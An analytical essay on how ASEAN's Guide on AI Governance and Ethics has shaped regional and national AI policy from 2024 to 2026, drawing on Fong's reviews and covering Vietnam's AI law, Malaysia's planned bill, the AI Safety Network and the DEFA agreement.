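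In June 2024, Fong judged that the Guide met this aim. It was then four months old, too recent for anyone to have seen it connect national frameworks. She qualified her verdict in the same paper, noting that national policies covered only part of the Guide, which could make them harder to fit together. She claimed more modestly that the Guide offered a "minimum common denominator" of safeguards and a start to regional discussion. She expected any significant collective movement beyond that to be "extremely challenging", and thought countries might each have to decide which parts to prioritise and how binding to make them.

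### Ten countries at different stages

Fong sorted ASEAN's ten members at the time into three groups. Brunei and Laos had no AI governance policy and did not discuss the subject in related plans. Cambodia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam mentioned it in wider plans for AI or the digital economy. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had specific AI governance policies, but these differed. Indonesia's voluntary guidelines addressed only businesses, Singapore's addressed organisations in general, and Malaysia's also covered people who use AI. Thailand was trying to introduce mandatory standards.

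Fong compared the Oxford Insights index with Cisco's survey and found that governments and companies were also unevenly prepared. The mismatch was clearest in Malaysia. Fong counts its government among the region's two readiest, yet only 46 per cent of its large firms rated themselves fully or moderately prepared, the lowest share of the six countries in her chart. In Thailand, whose government ranked lower, the share was 64 per cent.

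Both measures are inexact. Cisco's figures are large firms' own estimates, and two of the three parts of the Oxford Insights index cover the technology sector and data infrastructure rather than the government itself. Still, the comparison suggests why a single regional rule would be hard to write, since the same requirement could overstretch officials in one country and companies in another.

Fong hoped that an ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance, then only a proposal, would improve coordination. It would start with the uses of AI that could do the most harm, set milestones, and track each country's progress. Countries without policies could learn from those that had them, and members could explain their cultural and ethical differences to one another. She also suggested regional sandboxes, which are controlled trials of new products, supervised by regulators. A sandbox shared by Singapore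 and Vietnam, for example, could show whether regulators in both countries would accept the same test results.

### What ASEAN has agreed since

ASEAN has since set up the working group, and outside powers use it to cooperate with the region. In the chairman's statement from a summit with the United States, ASEAN (2025) welcomed American engagement on AI through the group. Japan and ASEAN also plan to use it to cooperate on AI safety.

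The plan with Japan includes a practical step towards interoperability. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, officials intend to map the Guide and its generative AI supplement against Japan's guidelines for business and an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A company that already follows the Japanese guidelines could then see which of ASEAN's recommendations it meets. The map would be less useful to a company expanding from Thailand to Vietnam, because it leaves out ASEAN members' own rules. It also differs from the milestones and progress tracking that Fong proposed.

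In 2025 ASEAN approved the generative AI supplement and a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030, meant to give governments practical tools for carrying out responsible AI policies. Kao (2026), in *Remarks by H.E. Dr. Kao Kim Hourn, Secretary-General of ASEAN*, called the Guide a "baseline standard" for the region, which is close to Fong's common denominator. But organisations are free to ignore the Guide, so it does not guarantee anyone a minimum level of protection.

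On 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Its tasks include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting the working group, according to CADE Project's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. Participation is voluntary, and the network cannot bind anyone. The leaders left its structure and funding for ministers to settle.

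By January 2026, Kuala Lumpur had been chosen as the base for the network's secretariat, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). In July, almost nine months after the declaration, Kao still said the network would be formally established "within this year". Members have agreed fairly quickly on non-binding documents but more slowly on an institution that needs staff and money, which is roughly what Fong's warning would suggest.

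In June 2026 Indonesia, a large ASEAN member, urged ASEAN countries to develop a shared framework for governing AI, according to Astro Awani's *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026). Ministers had endorsed the Guide more than two years earlier, so Indonesia evidently does not think the Guide is enough.

### What governments have done at home

National policies have moved faster than regional ones, and in different directions.

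| Country | AI governance policy in June 2024 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei | None | Voluntary national guide, 2025 |
| Laos | None | Drafting a national AI strategy |
| Cambodia | Mentioned in wider plans | Drafting a national AI strategy |
| Myanmar | Mentioned in wider plans | No completed AI strategy |
| Philippines | Mentioned in wider plans | National AI strategy |
| Vietnam | Mentioned in wider plans | AI law passed in December 2025, taking effect in stages from March 2026 |
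| Indonesia | Voluntary guidelines for businesses | Presidential regulation planned for early 2026 |
| Malaysia | Voluntary guidelines, including for users | AI bill due in parliament in early 2027 |
| Singapore | Voluntary guidelines for organisations | Voluntary frameworks |
| Thailand | Attempts at mandatory standards | AI law in draft, with no date for passage as of February 2026 |
| Timor-Leste | Not yet a member | No AI strategy |

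Brunei is the clearest case of the Guide's influence. It had no policy when Fong made her comparison, but in 2025 it published its own guide to AI governance and ethics. Fong noted in Fulcrum in February 2026 that Brunei cited the ASEAN Guide as a key source.

Vietnam took eighteen months to go from mentioning AI governance in wider plans to passing the first AI law in Southeast Asia. The law takes effect over four years, and the government planned to appoint the responsible authorities during 2026. Like the EU, Vietnam sorts AI systems by risk, but it uses fewer categories and applies them only to lawful systems, whereas the EU includes banned systems as its top category. Fong adds that the EU classifies systems by their use, while Vietnam classifies them by their impact. The same product could therefore fall into different categories in the two places.

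In early 2026, Thailand was revising its draft principles after a public consultation in 2025. It plans to let sector regulators decide which uses are high-risk. Indonesia's government has also taken a sectoral approach, covering fields such as finance, education and healthcare. But Fong describes the Indonesian plan as a "soft" law or framework, so the two countries could both regulate by sector and still impose very different obligations.

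Fong's review listed Malaysia's framework among the region's voluntary ones, but the government now proposes an AI Governance Bill that would regulate both developers and deployers, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). The Bill would impose stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight on high-risk systems, and the government expects to table it early in 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

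The Bill would also introduce a system for reporting AI incidents, so that the government can spot patterns of risk and adjust safeguards. Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo told parliament that the system would work with existing channels in each sector, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The government is also concerned that children may become emotionally dependent on AI companions. Fong's 2024 proposal to monitor psychological effects addressed a similar concern. If parliament passes the Bill, Malaysia, whose large firms rated themselves least prepared in Cisco's 2023 survey, will have a binding law before Singapore does, unless Singapore also changes course.

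### Similar principles, different duties

Fong is more optimistic about alignment in her 2026 review than in her 2024 paper. She finds that the region's governments now share a broadly similar understanding of AI governance principles, though they differ in how they implement them and how far they have got. She says governments usually issue voluntary guidance on AI and support it with binding laws on related subjects. In Singapore, for example, a lender can choose whether to follow the government's AI framework but must obey data protection law. She also finds that governments adapt foreign ideas, above all the EU's risk-based approach, to their own priorities and capacities.

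Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act* supports the first part of this reading, finding that countries in the region largely favour soft law because AI development there is still young. But Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste lack some of the binding laws meant to support voluntary guidance. Vietnam has made rules on AI itself binding, and Malaysia and Thailand want to do the same. If they do, several of ASEAN's largest economies will no longer have a voluntary approach. These countries may still be converging, but on binding duties for high-risk systems, which the Guide does not impose.

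Modern Diplomacy was much more pessimistic in January 2026, a month before Fong's review, describing "regulatory fragmentation" that ASEAN had yet to address. The two accounts are compatible because Fong mainly compares principles, while fragmentation concerns legal duties. The region's governments can all agree that AI should be fair but disagree about who must test a system, who checks the results and what happens if nobody does.

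A developer with a credit-scoring model could prepare one file on the model's training data, bias tests and human oversight, and use much of it in every country. In Singapore and Brunei, it could decide how far to follow the local AI guidance. In Vietnam, it would have to work out which of the law's risk categories the model falls into. In Thailand, under the current draft, it would have to wait for the financial regulator to decide whether credit scoring is high-risk. Shared principles would save the developer some work, but it would still need legal advice in each country.

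Some differences may be worth keeping. *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way*, a report by Brookings and the non-profit AI Safety Asia, describes the region's approach as "context-aware". Governments have prioritised open-source AI, multilingual language models and inclusive policymaking. The report also calls on them to fill major gaps. Fong similarly considers it sensible to customise rules, though doing so adds costs for companies that work across borders. Neither she nor Brookings estimates those costs.

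### How much of this did the Guide cause?

Similar principles are weak evidence of the Guide's influence, because ASEAN's members had other sources. Fong lists the OECD's AI principles, the EU's ethics guidelines, UNESCO's recommendation, the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST, and international ISO standards. ASEAN used some of the same documents to write the Guide, so two countries' principles may match the Guide's because they drew on the same sources.

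Timing also limits how much the Guide could have shaped members' rules. Four members had specific AI policies when Fong compared them, and several of these predated the Guide. Malaysia's national roadmap for 2021–25 already promoted responsible AI, according to Trajano (2025). The Guide's structure came from a Singaporean framework, so the influence there ran mostly from Singapore to the Guide.

Better evidence would come from a government that had no policy, adopted one after February 2024 and named the Guide as a source. Brunei meets all three conditions, but Vietnam meets only some, because Fong traces its law to the EU's risk-based approach and the more innovation-centred approaches of Japan and South Korea. Cambodia and Laos are drafting their strategies after completing readiness assessments designed by UNESCO, according to the Tech for Good Institute. The institute still counts six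 members with a national AI strategy, the same number as before the Guide.

Malaysia's Bill is harder to judge. It divides responsibility between developers and deployers, as the Guide does, but the EU similarly divides it between providers and deployers, and these terms are now common. A statement by the drafters about their sources would be better evidence than the resemblance.

The Guide's influence is easier to see in ASEAN's own work than in national rules, where the evidence of change comes mostly from one small country. The Guide recommended a regional working group, which now exists, and separate guidance on generative AI, which ASEAN issued a year later. Officials also have a common text to compare with those of partners such as Japan. Fong's more modest claim, that the Guide would give the region a starting point for discussion, is therefore well supported.

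### Pressure from the United States and China

Fong warns that rivalry between the United States and China could make national choices harder. One aim of the American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. China's governance principles have had little success in Southeast Asia, but its AI models are cheap and easy to customise, and their share of global use rose from 13 to about 30 per cent during 2025.

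Both China and the United States have influenced Malaysia. In May 2025 Malaysia announced that its national AI system used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that discourages preferential economic cooperation with countries that threaten essential American interests, on penalty of a return to 24 per cent tariffs. By 2026 Malaysia was calling for closer cooperation between ASEAN and China on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). China's influence over the region's rules may therefore be growing, as Fong thought it might.

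Other commentators see this rivalry as a reason for ASEAN to do more itself. Phar and Li (2026), in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, argue that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would help them manage crises but would not protect Southeast Asia from the side effects of advanced AI.

### A binding agreement with room for differences

ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. It is the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, and its common rules cover AI as well as digital trade, data flows, payments and cybersecurity (Cepeda 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). It takes effect 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May 2027.

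Before the signing, Fong expected DEFA to bring operational standards on AI closer together and limit fragmentation. Whether it can do so depends on what its AI provisions require, because even a binding treaty can require members only to cooperate. Kao described the AI part as "cooperation in emerging technologies" that would set the stage for regulation. The credit-scoring developer would benefit greatly if members had to accept each other's test results, but very little if they only had to exchange views on AI.

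The negotiators also had to allow for the differences that Fong described in 2024. Countries that are ready can go ahead with particular projects, and others can join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that this lets ASEAN avoid moving at the pace of its slowest member. This approach could also produce a group of well-prepared countries with compatible rules, while Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste remain outside.

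The first projects may cover digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents rather than AI. Singapore could give AI higher priority when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. Baharudin (2026) reports in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* that the country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has promised to work on aligning the region's approaches to AI governance and to invest in shared governance toolkits. Teo said that ASEAN's strength had "never been about being the same", and she did not propose identical rules.
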